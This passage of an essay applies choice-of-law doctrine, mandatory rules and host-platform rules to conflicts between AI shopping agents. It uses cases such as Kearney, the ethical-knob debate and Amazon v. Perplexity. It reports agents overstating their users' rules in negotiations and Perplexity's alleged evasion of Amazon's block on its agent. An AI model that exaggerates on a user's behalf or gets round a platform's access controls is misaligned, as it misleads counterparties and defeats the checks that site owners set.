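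Baxter argued that the two states would agree to this if they could negotiate. *From Politics to Efficiency in Choice of Law* (O'Hara and Ribstein, 1999) explains that each state would give up control of cases that matter less to it in return for control of cases that matter more. Suppose one kind of case is worth 10 points to State A and 2 to State B, and another kind is worth 2 to A and 10 to B. If every court applies its own law, and each case is equally likely to reach either state's courts, each state can expect (10 + 2)/2 = 6 points from one case of each kind. If each state gives way where it has less at stake, each gets 10.

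However, a state still gains in any single case by applying its own law. *General Thoughts on Choice-of-Law in a Federal System* compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Baxter compared the situation to a baseball game in which the first player to rule on a disputed play becomes the umpire. He wanted federal courts to be neutral umpires between the states.

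California's courts adopted comparative impairment, but without the neutral umpire. They insist that they decide only how far each state's law should reach, not which law is "better" or "worthier". In the casino case, they applied California law because the casino had advertised for customers in California. California could hardly protect its roads if such businesses were exempt, while applying its law would expose Nevada's bars to liability only if they sought Californian customers.

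This test is in some tension with the bargain that is supposed to justify it, because real negotiators would consider how much they cared about each policy as well as how badly a particular case would set it back. Vázquez and Bogue object that Baxter's test treats all policies as equally important, so it can't reliably reproduce what the legislatures would have wanted. In practice, California's courts do look at whether a state still cares about its law. In 1978 they let Louisiana law prevail over an old California statute on injuries to employees, partly because no California court had squarely applied the statute to a business's claim of that kind.

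### Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney

Salomon Smith Barney, a national brokerage firm, handled stock options for employees of the telecommunications company WorldCom. According to the complaint, staff at its Atlanta office recorded phone calls with clients in California without telling them. Two of those clients, Kelly Kearney and Mark Levy, sued on behalf of all the office's Californian clients. They wanted a court order against secret recording and money for the calls the firm had already recorded.

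California law forbade anyone to record a confidential call without the consent of everyone on it. Georgia law also banned secretly recording private conversations, unless one person on the call consented, and that person could be the one recording. The trial court dismissed the case. California's Court of Appeal agreed, reasoning that Georgia had the greater interest in applying its law. In 2006 the California Supreme Court unanimously reversed part of that decision.

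The Supreme Court first found that the laws differed and that both covered calls between the two states. The clients then argued that the conflict was false because Georgia's law protected privacy in Georgia, and the recordings had not invaded anyone's privacy there. The court held that the conflict was true because people in Georgia also relied on the law to know what they could record, and Georgia had a legitimate interest in protecting them from liability.

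Next the court compared the harm to each state's purpose. California's legislature had declared in 1967 that it wanted to protect the privacy of the state's people. The law's main sponsor had listed its requirement of all-party consent first among four major changes. California's courts had enforced the requirement vigorously, and the legislature had kept adding related protections. If out-of-state offices were exempt, many companies could secretly record their Californian customers. Companies that operated only in California would also be at a disadvantage.

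Applying California law would harm Georgia's interests much less. It would not reduce anyone's privacy in Georgia, and it would affect only calls to or from California, which the firm could identify by caller ID or by asking. Above all, Georgia allowed secret recording but didn't require it, so a broker who announced the recording at the start of each call would obey both laws.

The two states' laws therefore didn't create a norm conflict like Ana and Ben's. The court still found a true conflict because it considered the laws' purposes as well as what they required. It judged the harm to Georgia by what a brokerage would lose by obeying both laws. The brokerage could still keep recordings in case a client later disputed an instruction. It would lose only the ability to make them secretly, which the court considered a relatively minor impairment.

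This argument needs care, because when one law forbids what another permits, obeying both means obeying the stricter one. *General Thoughts on Choice-of-Law in a Federal System* points out that applying both laws is therefore not neutral. Every law balances one person's freedom against other people's interests, and applying both discards the balance struck by the more permissive one. If the court had relied only on the possibility of obeying both laws, prohibitions would always override permissions. Its reasoning is more convincing because it also showed that firms could keep almost everything they had a good reason to want.

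The court made an exception for past calls, letting the clients seek an order against future secret recording but not damages for calls already recorded. Earlier decisions had disagreed about which state's law governed such calls, so the firm could reasonably have relied on Georgia's. Damages could not deter recordings it had already made, and the court thought that refusing them would do little harm to California's purpose, while awarding them would do more harm to Georgia's. The decision put out-of-state firms on notice that they could owe damages for future violations.

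Agents could treat new rulings the same way. If an arbiter decides today that Ben's shop must delete certain conversations, Ben shouldn't have to compensate customers for records he kept in good faith last month.

### Ana's ban on records and Ben's duty to keep them

Ana's and Ben's rules are harder to reconcile than California's and Georgia's were, because Ben's rule requires a record and Ana's forbids one even if the shop announces it. The brokerage raised a similar problem when it pointed to an industry rule that required some firms to record every call. The court replied that those firms could still tell their customers about the recording. An announcement before the first message would let Ana's agent leave before there was anything to record, but it wouldn't help Ana and Ben complete a sale.

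To compare what the rules protect, the agents need to know why each user has them. Suppose Ana wants to stop advertisers from building a profile of her, and Ben wants evidence in case a customer disputes a sale. If Ben's shop stores its records securely and shares them with nobody, a record would serve his purpose without harming hers. The conflict is then false, and his rule should apply.

If the shop does share its records with advertisers, but the agents end their conversation without a sale, the conflict is again false, but this time Ana's rule should apply because there is no sale to dispute. If the shop shares nothing and has only told Ana's agent its opening hours, neither rule's purpose is at stake, so the agents need a default, such as deleting whatever nobody has a reason to keep.

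Suppose instead that Ana wants the conversation deleted because she is about to leave a dangerous partner and her agent has given the shop her new address. Ben wants it kept because he has lost money to customers who misquoted what his shop had promised. This is a true conflict. If the shop deletes the conversation, it still has a receipt to prove the sale, but no evidence of what its agent said about the battery. If it keeps the conversation, a leak could reveal where Ana lives, and nobody could undo that. Keeping the conversation would damage Ana's purpose more than deleting it would damage Ben's, so under comparative impairment the agents should follow Ana's rule.

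But the agents can often do better than choosing one rule. Currie later advised courts facing a true conflict to check whether a "more moderate and restrained interpretation" of one state's policy would avoid it. The Supreme Court of California has warned that what looks like a single rule may have parts that serve different purposes. Ben's duty to keep a whole conversation, for example, covers both the promises he may need to prove and personal details he has no use for.

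The shop could therefore keep a short statement of the price, the date, the laptop's condition and any promises about it, which would give Ben the evidence he wanted. It would store this statement for 90 days under an order number and delete the rest of the conversation, including Ana's address, once the laptop arrived.

This solution departs from the wording of both rules, so each user would have to authorise it. Ana could do so by writing, "Keep no record of my conversations, because I don't want anyone to store my address. A receipt without it is fine." Ben could write that his shop must keep enough to prove the terms of each sale.

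### Reasons that an agent can check

Most instructions don't come with reasons, so this method depends on users stating what each important rule protects and, if possible, what else would protect it. The alternatives are especially useful because they give the agents something to propose. For example, Ben's agent can't guess that a receipt without an address would satisfy Ana.

An agent also needs a way to check the other side's reasons. In *Kearney*, the judges could find the law's purpose in its text, the sponsor's statement and decades of court decisions. Ben might similarly be able to show that he published the policy before Ana's agent arrived, that he applies it to every customer, and that his disputes usually begin within 90 days. If he has never consulted a record in a dispute, or deletes conversations whenever a good customer asks, deleting Ana's would probably do him little harm.

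Ana's reason is harder to check. She has no public history of enforcing her rule, and evidence that she is in danger could reveal what she wants to hide. She could choose from a short list of standard reasons, such as "advertising" or "personal safety", which would tell Ben less than her full story. If he needed proof, a service that both users trusted could examine her evidence and tell him only whether the reason was genuine.

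Users can also overstate their reasons, and their agents may do it for them, as agents in Pan and colleagues' negotiations overstated their users' rules. If the most serious reason always prevailed, shoppers would soon claim falsely, through their agents, to be in danger.

A few precautions would make this harder:

- Users should record their reasons before the agents meet. Ben then couldn't invent a reason to outweigh Ana's after reading it.
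- A reason should bind the person who gives it. If Ben says he needs records only for disputes, he shouldn't be able to use them for marketing.
- The comparison should depend on consequences that both sides can examine, such as what evidence Ben would have left, and not on how strongly either user words a complaint.

These precautions won't stop a user who prepares a false reason and doesn't mind being bound by it. Bargaining can discourage some exaggeration by making people give something up to get what they claim to value, but it also creates other incentives to misreport.

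### Can anyone know what a rule is for?

Lea Brilmayer, a leading critic of interest analysis, argued in 1980 that Currie's method leads courts to invent legislative purposes rather than discover them. Legislatures usually write laws with local cases in mind and don't consider disputes that cross a border. Vázquez and Bogue develop this objection using Currie's example of married women's contracts. Currie assumed that Massachusetts wanted to protect wives, but the purpose of its law may have been to keep them under their husbands' control. Even if the aim was protection, the legislature had balanced it against the interests of local creditors. It might have struck a different balance for out-of-state creditors, who could respond by refusing to do business with anyone from Massachusetts.

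Users' rules are less vulnerable to this objection. An agent can ask Ana what she meant, which a court can't do with a legislature from the 1870s. Ana is also one person, so her reason isn't a compromise among hundreds of legislators with different motives. The objection does apply when an agent supplies a missing reason itself. A language model can produce a plausible purpose for almost any rule, and an agent working for Ben would probably choose one that lets Ben win. If a user hasn't given a reason, the agent should ask for one or treat the rule as applying in full.

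A similar change is under way in American law. Vázquez and Bogue report that the draft of a new Restatement of Conflict of Laws, an influential summary like the one on agency, lets courts presume that a state's law has a broad scope. Specific rules then settle overlaps between states' laws. The draft doesn't ask courts to imagine what a legislature would have wanted.

Some rules also rest on principle rather than on a benefit to anyone in particular. Vázquez and Bogue note that a legislature may pass a law because it considers the law just, and may want it to apply everywhere. Ana may likewise object to any recording of what she says, even if it couldn't harm her. Agents using this method can't dismiss her rule as irrelevant to a particular conversation, because any recording would defeat its purpose. They would also struggle to compare her objection with Ben's potential losses.

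### Bias and unpredictable results

Interest analysis tends to favor the law of whoever decides the case. Currie told courts to apply their own law in true conflicts, and O'Hara and Ribstein point out that this lets plaintiffs choose the law by choosing the court. Comparative impairment was meant to correct this bias, but a state court that applies it still weighs its own state's interests against another's. In *Jurisdictional Realism*, Brilmayer and Seidell ask how one state's courts are supposed to determine when another state's law applies, given that they have no authority over that law.

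Judges sometimes overcome this bias. California's judges chose Louisiana law in 1978, and in *Kearney* they protected the brokerage from damages under their own state's statute. But those judges had no personal stake in the result and had to publish their reasons, whereas Ana's agent works for Ana. If it decided which user's purpose would be harmed more, Ben would have little reason to accept its answer, so the comparison needs an arbiter that both users have accepted.

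The results are also hard to predict. In *Kearney*, two California courts weighed the interests of the same two states and reached opposite conclusions. O'Hara and Ribstein make a similar criticism of the casino decision, arguing that the damage to each state's policy depended partly on how many drunk drivers came from Nevada and how bars would respond to liability, which the court had no good way to measure. They also cite the law professor Larry Kramer, who objected that Baxter's test compares "apples and oranges". There is no common scale for weighing accident prevention against the question of who should pay for accidents, or Ana's privacy against Ben's evidence.

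One reply is to compare the rules' purposes once for each common type of conflict and make the result a fixed rule. Baxter himself wanted federal courts to develop specific rules, which are easier to predict and enforce. Since *Kearney*, businesses have known that they must tell Californian customers when they are recording a call. A marketplace could similarly decide that shops may keep the terms of a sale for 90 days but must delete the rest of the conversation. Agents could apply that rule without revealing their users' reasons, although it would sometimes give the wrong answer for an unusual user such as Ana. People would then compare purposes when choosing connecting factors and defaults, and agents would need to do so only in exceptional cases.

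The choice among modern methods also seems to matter less than their supporters claimed. In *The Choice-of-Law Revolution: An Empirical Study* (1992), the law professor Patrick Borchers compared court decisions under the traditional place-based rules with decisions under interest analysis and its modern rivals. Courts that used the modern methods applied their own state's law more often and ruled more often for the person seeking compensation. But the modern methods produced similar results despite their different theories. This suggests that judges used the freedom these methods gave them to reach results they already preferred. The study doesn't prove that the methods caused the change, since courts that abandoned the old rules may have differed in other ways.

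An AI arbiter could have preferences, such as siding with privacy or with whoever sounds more vulnerable, that its written explanations might not reveal. Before relying on it, users could give it many pairs of conflicts that differ only in irrelevant details, such as which side speaks first or whose agent runs on the same model as the arbiter, and check whether the winner changes.

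## Rules that no user can opt out of

Some legal rules apply whatever the parties have chosen, and they may override part of the law a court has chosen to apply. Lawyers call these mandatory rules, and agents need something similar. Ana and Ben can agree on which of their own rules gives way, but they can't agree to break the law or harm somebody else.

### Two limits on the chosen law

The European Union's Rome I regulation sets two such limits for contracts. Article 9 concerns overriding mandatory provisions, rules that a country regards as crucial to its public interests, such as its political, social or economic organisation. That country's courts apply them whichever law governs the rest of the contract. If a French firm sells computers to a country under a French embargo, a French court will apply the embargo even if the contract chooses Swiss law. A court may also give effect to another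 country's overriding rules, but only if the parties must perform the contract there and those rules make performance unlawful.

Under the public policy exception in Article 21, a court may refuse to apply a provision of the chosen law if applying it in the case would be "manifestly incompatible" with the public policy of the court's own country. For example, a European court would not enforce a foreign rule that let a lender make a borrower work unpaid until the debt was cleared.

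A court applies an embargo directly, without examining the chosen law. The public policy exception only removes a provision of that law, so the court may need a replacement. Governatori and colleagues say a formal model of conflict of laws must handle both situations. Their logic includes strict rules, which have no exceptions, and defeaters, which block a conclusion without establishing another. An embargo resembles a strict rule, and the public policy exception resembles a defeater. Agents that strike out an unlawful term would likewise need a default to replace it.

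### Consumer protection

Most people come across mandatory rules when they shop. Under article 6 of Rome I, a consumer and a business may choose the law for their contract, but the consumer keeps any protection that the law of their home country doesn't allow a contract to remove. This applies if the business operates in that country or directs its activities there. Having a website that people there can open is not enough on its own to count as directing activities there, and the site's language and currency are not relevant.

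If Ana lives in the EU and Ben's shop directs its business to her country, article 6 would settle their conflict over returns. EU law generally gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase from a business, and a contract can't remove that right. Ana's right would override Ben's no-return rule even if the agents had agreed that his rules governed returns, and she would not have to offer him anything in exchange. Ben could still offer her 30 days, because the law sets only a minimum.

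Rules therefore differ in how easily the parties can avoid them:

| Kind of rule | Can a contract change it? | Can the parties avoid it by choosing another country's law? |
|---|---|---|
| Default rule, such as where the seller delivers | Yes | Yes |
| Protective rule, such as a consumer's right to withdraw | No | Sometimes, but not if the business directs its activities to the consumer's country |
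| Overriding mandatory provision, such as an embargo | No | No, at least in the courts of the country that made it |

Under Article 3, the parties to a deal can't avoid a country's protective rules by choosing a foreign law if everything else about the deal is located in that country.

Courts keep the exceptions narrow. The introduction to Rome I reserves public policy and overriding provisions for "exceptional circumstances", and requires courts to read "overriding" more narrowly than "cannot be derogated from by agreement". The regulation aims, among other things, for courts in different countries to apply the same law to the same contract. If every court could treat any local rule as crucial, the result would depend on where somebody sued, and the parties could not rely on the law they had chosen.

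Agents would face the same problem if users could declare that their own rules override other users' rules, because Ana and Ben would both do so for their rules on records. So a mandatory rule for agents has to come from someone other than the two users.

### What binds an agent

The law binds Ana and Ben, and in most countries it doesn't recognise their agents as persons. But an agent's actions can still break the law, as Kolt points out in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026). In Kolt's example, a start-up founder leaves the company's early work to three AI agents. One collects material from websites, possibly against their terms of service. Another looks for product ideas in patents and may infringe them. The third writes forecasts for investors that may be optimistic enough to count as fraud.

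*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes designing AI systems to follow the rules that would apply to a person doing the same thing, even where those rules don't legally apply to the system. It calls this a lower bound because plenty of harmful behaviour is legal. Under this proposal, two agents with conflicting rules would remove unlawful instructions before doing anything else. If Ben told his agent to describe a cracked screen as undamaged, Ana's agent shouldn't have to bargain over that instruction or weigh the interest it protects.

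Data protection law would settle only part of the conflict over records. In the EU, Ben needs a lawful reason to keep personal data and may not keep it longer than that reason requires. If Ana objects to his using her data for direct marketing, he has to stop. However, he may keep what he needs to defend a legal claim, and tax law will usually require him to keep an invoice for several years, even if Ana wants no record of the sale. The two of them would still have to agree on how much of the conversation he keeps as evidence.

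Companies that provide AI models add their own limits, which users can't switch off. These limits work like mandatory rules within one agent, but they don't bind the other side. Ana's agent may run on a model that refuses to threaten people while Ben's runs on a model with looser limits. Kolt and colleagues also criticise provider rules because companies write them with little public input and often don't disclose important decisions about them. Democratic lawmaking is at least meant to be open and accountable, which is a good reason to give the law priority over a provider's preferences. A provider may still reasonably refuse to let its model do some legal things.

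### Which country's law?

Suppose Ana lives in Germany, Ben's shop is in Texas, Ana's agent runs on a server in Ireland, and a Californian company developed the model. Kolt and colleagues list several possible sources of the law an agent should follow: where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, and where the people its actions affect are. They also ask who has the authority to choose among these laws, naming legislators, courts, developers and users as possibilities.

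An agent will often have to work out for itself which country's rules apply. Kolt and colleagues suggest that it could use location data, information about its user and any agreement on the governing law, and then consult an up-to-date collection of that country's rules. They also want tests of how accurately agents do this.

The best starting point for deciding which country's mandatory rules apply seems to be where the affected people are, because those rules often exist to protect them. But an agent may not know where an outsider lives, and several countries' rules may cover the same act. Following the stricter rule, as the brokerage in *Kearney* could, doesn't help if one country requires a record that another forbids. A court would start with its own country's overriding rules, but an agent has to act before anyone knows which court will hear the case, if any does. The safest course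 is not to make the deal until someone has settled which rules apply.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a technical system for connecting agents to the law. A registry would link each AI system to a person or company that is legally responsible for it. Machine-readable legal documents would govern each AI system, and software would check its actions against them as it worked. Those documents could incorporate the laws in force at the time. Ben could then find out who is responsible for Ana's agent, but only if she had registered it. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as a limit and testing it in practice as an open question.

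They also ask what should happen when several agents of one organisation conflict, and which agent commands which. The organisation can settle this by ranking its agents. They also raise the harder problem of agents from different organisations cooperating to break the law, for example by fixing prices.

Suppose Ben and a rival each tell their agents to keep laptop prices high. Their rules don't conflict, because the agents can satisfy both users by agreeing on a price. But the customers who pay that price have no agent in the conversation. A method that only resolves conflicts between users' rules would not protect these customers, so they need a law against price-fixing.

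### The ethical knob

Price-fixing is an easy case because most countries already forbid it. Philosophers and lawyers have debated the harder question of whether the owners of driverless cars should choose how their cars behave in a crash that will kill someone.

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a control for self-driving cars with three settings. An altruistic car saves other people before its passengers, an egoistic car saves its passengers first, and an impartial car gives everyone's life the same weight. If the passengers aren't in danger, the setting makes no difference and the car minimises deaths.

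The knob would also change who is legally responsible. A driver who swerves into a pedestrian to stay alive can often plead necessity. A programmer who made that choice for the car months earlier was in no danger, and may not have that defence. A passenger who sets the knob may be able to plead necessity, but might still have to pay compensation and a higher insurance premium.

Real crashes are uncertain, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns smoothly. The passenger's life gets a weight *x* between 0 and 1, and the other person's gets 1 − *x*. The car swerves, putting its passenger at risk, if

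*x* · *p* < (1 − *x*) · *q*

where *p* is the probability that swerving kills the passenger and *q* is the probability that going straight kills the other person. Suppose *x* is 0.6, *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.9. The two sides are 0.30 and 0.36, so the car swerves. If *q* is only 0.7, the right side falls to 0.28 and the car goes straight, although an impartial car would still have swerved.

At a more extreme setting, such as an *x* of 0.95, the car will go straight and certainly kill a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this should be legal, and leave each legal system to set "the threshold for acceptable selfishness". Their proposal would therefore let owners choose *x* but, in effect, put a mandatory cap on it.

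### The case for one mandatory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller had already argued that free choice would leave everyone worse off. Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, summarises their example. Three people travel in two cars, one alone and two together, and each is equally likely to be the one alone. The cars get into a situation where everyone in one of them must die.

If both cars protect their own passengers, and each is equally likely to be the one that decides, the expected number of deaths is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. If both cars minimise deaths, only the person travelling alone dies. Each person's risk of death is therefore one in two when the cars protect their own passengers and one in three when they minimise deaths.

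The trouble is that each person can do better still by being the only selfish one. The table extends the example to show the risk for one of the three, Johanna, assuming that the car she is in follows her setting:

| Johanna's risk of death | The others' cars minimise deaths | The others' cars protect their own passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna's car minimises deaths | 33% | 67% |
| Johanna's car protects its passengers | 17% | 50% |

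If only Johanna is selfish, she dies only when she is alone and the other car decides, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2, or about 17%. Her choice raises the risk for each of the others from 33% to 50%. Whatever settings the others choose, the selfish setting lowers her risk by about 17 percentage points. The same is true for them, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone chooses the selfish setting and ends up with a 50% risk instead of 33%. Gogoll and Müller concluded that governments should require every car to minimise harm.

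The argument depends on several assumptions:

- **Everyone faces similar risks.** In this example, someone who is always alone dies every time under the mandatory setting, but only half the time if all cars are selfish. The mandatory setting benefits only people who are alone less than half the time.
- **People put their own survival first.** There is some evidence for this. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, even when they imagined their own child on board. But Contissa and colleagues report that participants preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers, and that most seemed to oppose a law requiring impartial cars. These were answers to surveys, so actual buyers might behave differently.
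- **The rule doesn't put people off driverless cars.** Feess and Muehlheusser (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that it might. Driverless cars should have fewer accidents, so a rule that minimises deaths in each dilemma could cost lives overall if it keeps people in ordinary cars. A rule that somewhat favors passengers might then save more people.
- **Someone can enforce it.** If owners can secretly change the setting, the dilemma returns, and the people who obey the law face the highest risk.

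### Moral disagreement and personal freedom

A lower risk of death won't persuade someone who thinks it is wrong to sacrifice one person for others. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović rejects both freely chosen and mandatory ethics settings for this reason. A selfish car uses strangers merely as a means of keeping its passenger alive, without their consent. A mandatory setting treats the people it sacrifices the same way, except that the state makes the choice.

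A mandatory setting also takes a serious moral decision away from individuals. Bracanović cites a German government commission on driverless cars, which warned that the state would be acting "in a very paternalistic manner". A public vote would not remove this objection, since majorities can be wrong about moral questions. Bracanović also compares the mandatory setting to a hospital that kills a healthy patient to provide organs for five others. Even people who care only about how many lives are saved might reject such a hospital, because patients would be afraid to go there.

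Bracanović proposes giving cars no setting that chooses between lives. But a car still has to do something when a crash is coming, and always braking in its lane also determines who dies. Governments would have to impose this solution too, or owners could install selfish settings. It is therefore another common rule, though perhaps one that more people could accept, because nobody has to rank the victims.

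The appeal to personal freedom is weaker. It would be strong if the knob affected only the person who set it, but much of the risk falls on pedestrians, and a person's freedom to accept danger doesn't include choosing how much danger others face.

### When everyone should follow the same rule

Harm to outsiders is the clearest reason for a rule that no user can opt out of. Ana and Ben can take whatever risks they like with each other, but the owner of a stolen laptop can't bargain with them. A law could require shops to keep the serial number and the seller's name for every used laptop they buy. That would help the owner without requiring Ben to save his conversation with Ana.

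Another reason for such rules is to prevent a race to the bottom, in which each user gains by lowering a standard but all of them lose when everyone does it. Agents might start one by exaggerating how firm their users' rules are. Ana's agent may win concessions if it is the only one exaggerating, but if every agent does it, none of them can believe the others, and they will miss deals that both users wanted. A ban on false statements would then serve everyone, provided that someone could detect violations. But in the negotiations that Pan, Lyu and colleagues ran, exaggeration was only weakly related to the payout, so agents may have less to gain from it than this argument assumes.

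Some rules are worth little unless everyone keeps them. If Ben deletes a conversation with Ana but his chat supplier keeps a copy, Ana has gained little privacy. Other rules, like driving on the right, are useful mainly because everyone does the same thing. If all agents used one format to identify their users, an agent that used a different format would only make itself harder to deal with. A published standard may be enough for a rule like that, whereas preventing a race to the bottom usually requires penalties.

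Agents could start with a common cooperative default that users are free to change, which is a milder option than a mandatory rule. Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2023), in *Self-nudging is more ethical, but less efficient than social nudging*, had 1,080 people play a ten-day game in which they could contribute to a shared pot. Some players set their own default contribution, while others started with a default of giving everything or nothing. Letting people set their own default was less efficient than starting them at giving everything, but raised fewer ethical concerns. A default wouldn't be enough to protect outsiders, because the users most likely to harm them could opt out.

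These reasons don't apply to most of what Ana and Ben might disagree about, such as the price or the delivery date. Ana and Ben bear the consequences of those decisions themselves, so they should be free to make them.

### Whoever writes the rule decides for everyone

Even a rule that treats everyone equally involves a moral choice. Contissa and colleagues describe a car that can go straight, with a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by. A car that minimises expected deaths goes straight, because that gives 0.9 expected deaths, while swerving gives 1.8 (3 × 0.6). Another proposal, inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, has the car protect whichever person faces the greatest risk. That car swerves, because the highest risk to any one person is then 60% instead of 90%.

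Both rules are impartial. Contissa and colleagues prefer the first, arguing that someone who didn't know which of the four people they would be should want the car to go straight, because their risk of death would be 22.5% instead of 45%. Others might think it unfair to put nearly all the risk on one person. If owners choose the rule, cars following different rules can share the road. A mandatory setting imposes one answer even on people who think it is seriously wrong, and any mistake in it affects every car.

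Laws can also be unjust, and people sometimes change them by breaking them. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that strict compliance can do harm and that AI systems that never resisted the law would create other problems. If every agent refused to take part in a peaceful but illegal protest, people who relied on those agents would find it harder to protest.

Lawmakers can reduce this drawback by setting a limit instead of a single answer. A cap on the ethical knob would forbid the most selfish settings and let owners choose among the rest, just as consumer law sets a minimum that shops may exceed. For the laptop sale, a law could let shops keep conversations for at most 90 days and let Ana and Ben agree on any shorter period. Lawmakers would still have to choose the 90 days, and people who needed longer would have to accept the limit.

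## When one party owns the place where agents meet

The law leaves most of Ana and Ben's possible disagreements open, because either choice is legal. If their agents meet on a site that someone owns, such as a marketplace, a chat channel or a shared workspace, the owner, or host, can settle them. Under the simplest territorial rule, every visiting agent follows the host's rules for as long as it stays.

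### Why visitors might follow the host's rules

Suppose the two agents meet on a marketplace that neither user owns. The marketplace keeps every conversation for 30 days and requires sellers to accept returns for 14 days. Those two rules would settle both conflicts without either user having to give way to the other.

One reason to follow the owner's rules is consent. Nobody forced either agent to enter, and an agent that reads the rules and then enters has accepted them, if its user authorized it to. Ana's ban on records is a hard rule, so her agent would have to ask her first or stay out.

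Host rules can also give users fair notice. Ana can't read Ben's private instructions before their agents meet, but both can read a marketplace's terms before deciding whether to send an agent there.

A single rule for all visitors also saves a lot of work. If *n* visitors each bring their own rules, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs might conflict, or 4,950 pairs for 100 visitors. One host rule on records means that these pairs don't have to negotiate about records separately. The host also wrote the rule before knowing who would meet whom, so it is unlikely to favor one visitor over another. The host can usually enforce the rule because it controls the storage and can remove anyone who breaks the rule.

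### When the host has a stake in the deal

In the original example, the agents talk in the chat of Ben's shop, so "follow the host" means "follow Ben", who would keep the record for 90 days and refuse returns. He treats all his customers alike, but a rule can be the same for every visitor and still favor the host over each of them.

Consent also means less when a host is hard to avoid. Ana can buy a laptop somewhere else, but it is harder to leave for a seller whose customers all use one marketplace or an employee whose firm uses one workspace. Their presence there is weak evidence that they accept the rules. The host also fails to give notice if it hides its rules or changes them after the agents have entered.

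A large platform may combine these problems by selling its own goods, offering its own shopping agent and deciding whether rival agents can enter. Amazon is in roughly this position, and its dispute with the AI start-up Perplexity has become the main test of what a host can forbid.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional AI agent called the Assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon traces its dispute with Perplexity to November 2024. According to Amazon's complaint, as Retail Insight Network reports, an earlier Perplexity tool placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025) reports that Perplexity agreed to stop but later started again. Amazon's terms prohibit "any use of data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools".

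On August 19, 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. The complaint alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded the barrier, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Much of the argument was about the user-agent string, a short text that a browser sends to identify itself to a website. Amazon wanted Comet's string to show when the Assistant was active. Perplexity chose not to use such a string, which would also have let Amazon block the Assistant.

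On October 31, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba told Perplexity to stop its agents from "covertly" intruding into Amazon's store (*Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued within days, arguing that trespass is just as unlawful when it involves "code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying.

Amazon relied on two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California statute. *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company used people's Facebook accounts with their consent, was a helpful precedent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the company's access was unauthorized once Facebook had sent it a letter telling it to stop, despite the users' consent. No court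 had yet applied this precedent to AI agents.

On March 9, 2026, the district court in California ordered Perplexity to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). The order was a preliminary injunction, which is temporary and lasts while a case continues. The judge had called it a close decision. According to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, the judge sharply distinguished a user's consent from the platform's authorization and held that Perplexity needed both. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it the following week, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

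### Who entered the store?

On August 4, 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Their opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, written by Judge Milan Smith (2026), depends on who "accessed" Amazon's computers, because the CFAA required Amazon to show, among other things, that Perplexity itself had done so.

The court looked at what happens when somebody uses the Assistant:

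1. The browser on the user's own computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions on what to do next.
4. The user's browser carries them out on Amazon's site.

On this evidence, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The Assistant doesn't count as accessing them either, because the Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court held that the Assistant is a tool and not a person. That leaves the user, who has an Amazon account and is allowed access. The judges in *Power Ventures* assumed that the company accessed Facebook's computers and discussed only whether it was authorized, so their decision didn't settle who accesses Amazon's.

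Smith added that the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts must read any real ambiguity in favor of the accused. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, its users might be guilty of helping it, and the court doubted that Congress meant to criminalize people for shopping with an AI browser. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the court either. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but it was unclear how much customers would blame Amazon for that, since they had chosen to use the Assistant. Perplexity argued that Amazon's own expert couldn't fully reproduce the security risks that researchers had described. None of the expert's examples involved Amazon's site, and only one involved a shopping site.

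EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling as a "commonsense technical interpretation" of the Act. But the ruling makes the result depend on how Perplexity built its product. If an agent did the same shopping for Ana but ran on its developer's servers and logged in from there, a court might decide that the developer had accessed the store's site.

### What the ruling leaves open

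The court stressed that it was not creating a legal regime for AI agents. It didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort law, which covers wrongs like trespass. It also left open whether different evidence could show that Perplexity controls the Assistant closely enough for Perplexity itself to count as entering Amazon's servers.

The largest gap is contract law, because Smith wrote in a footnote that the outcome doesn't affect Amazon's ability to regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". Amazon may therefore still forbid its customers to use agents on its site, even though an agent that visits anyway probably isn't hacking. In an earlier dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that collected data from public profiles, the courts similarly allowed the collection under the hacking law but upheld LinkedIn's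 right to ban it in its terms.

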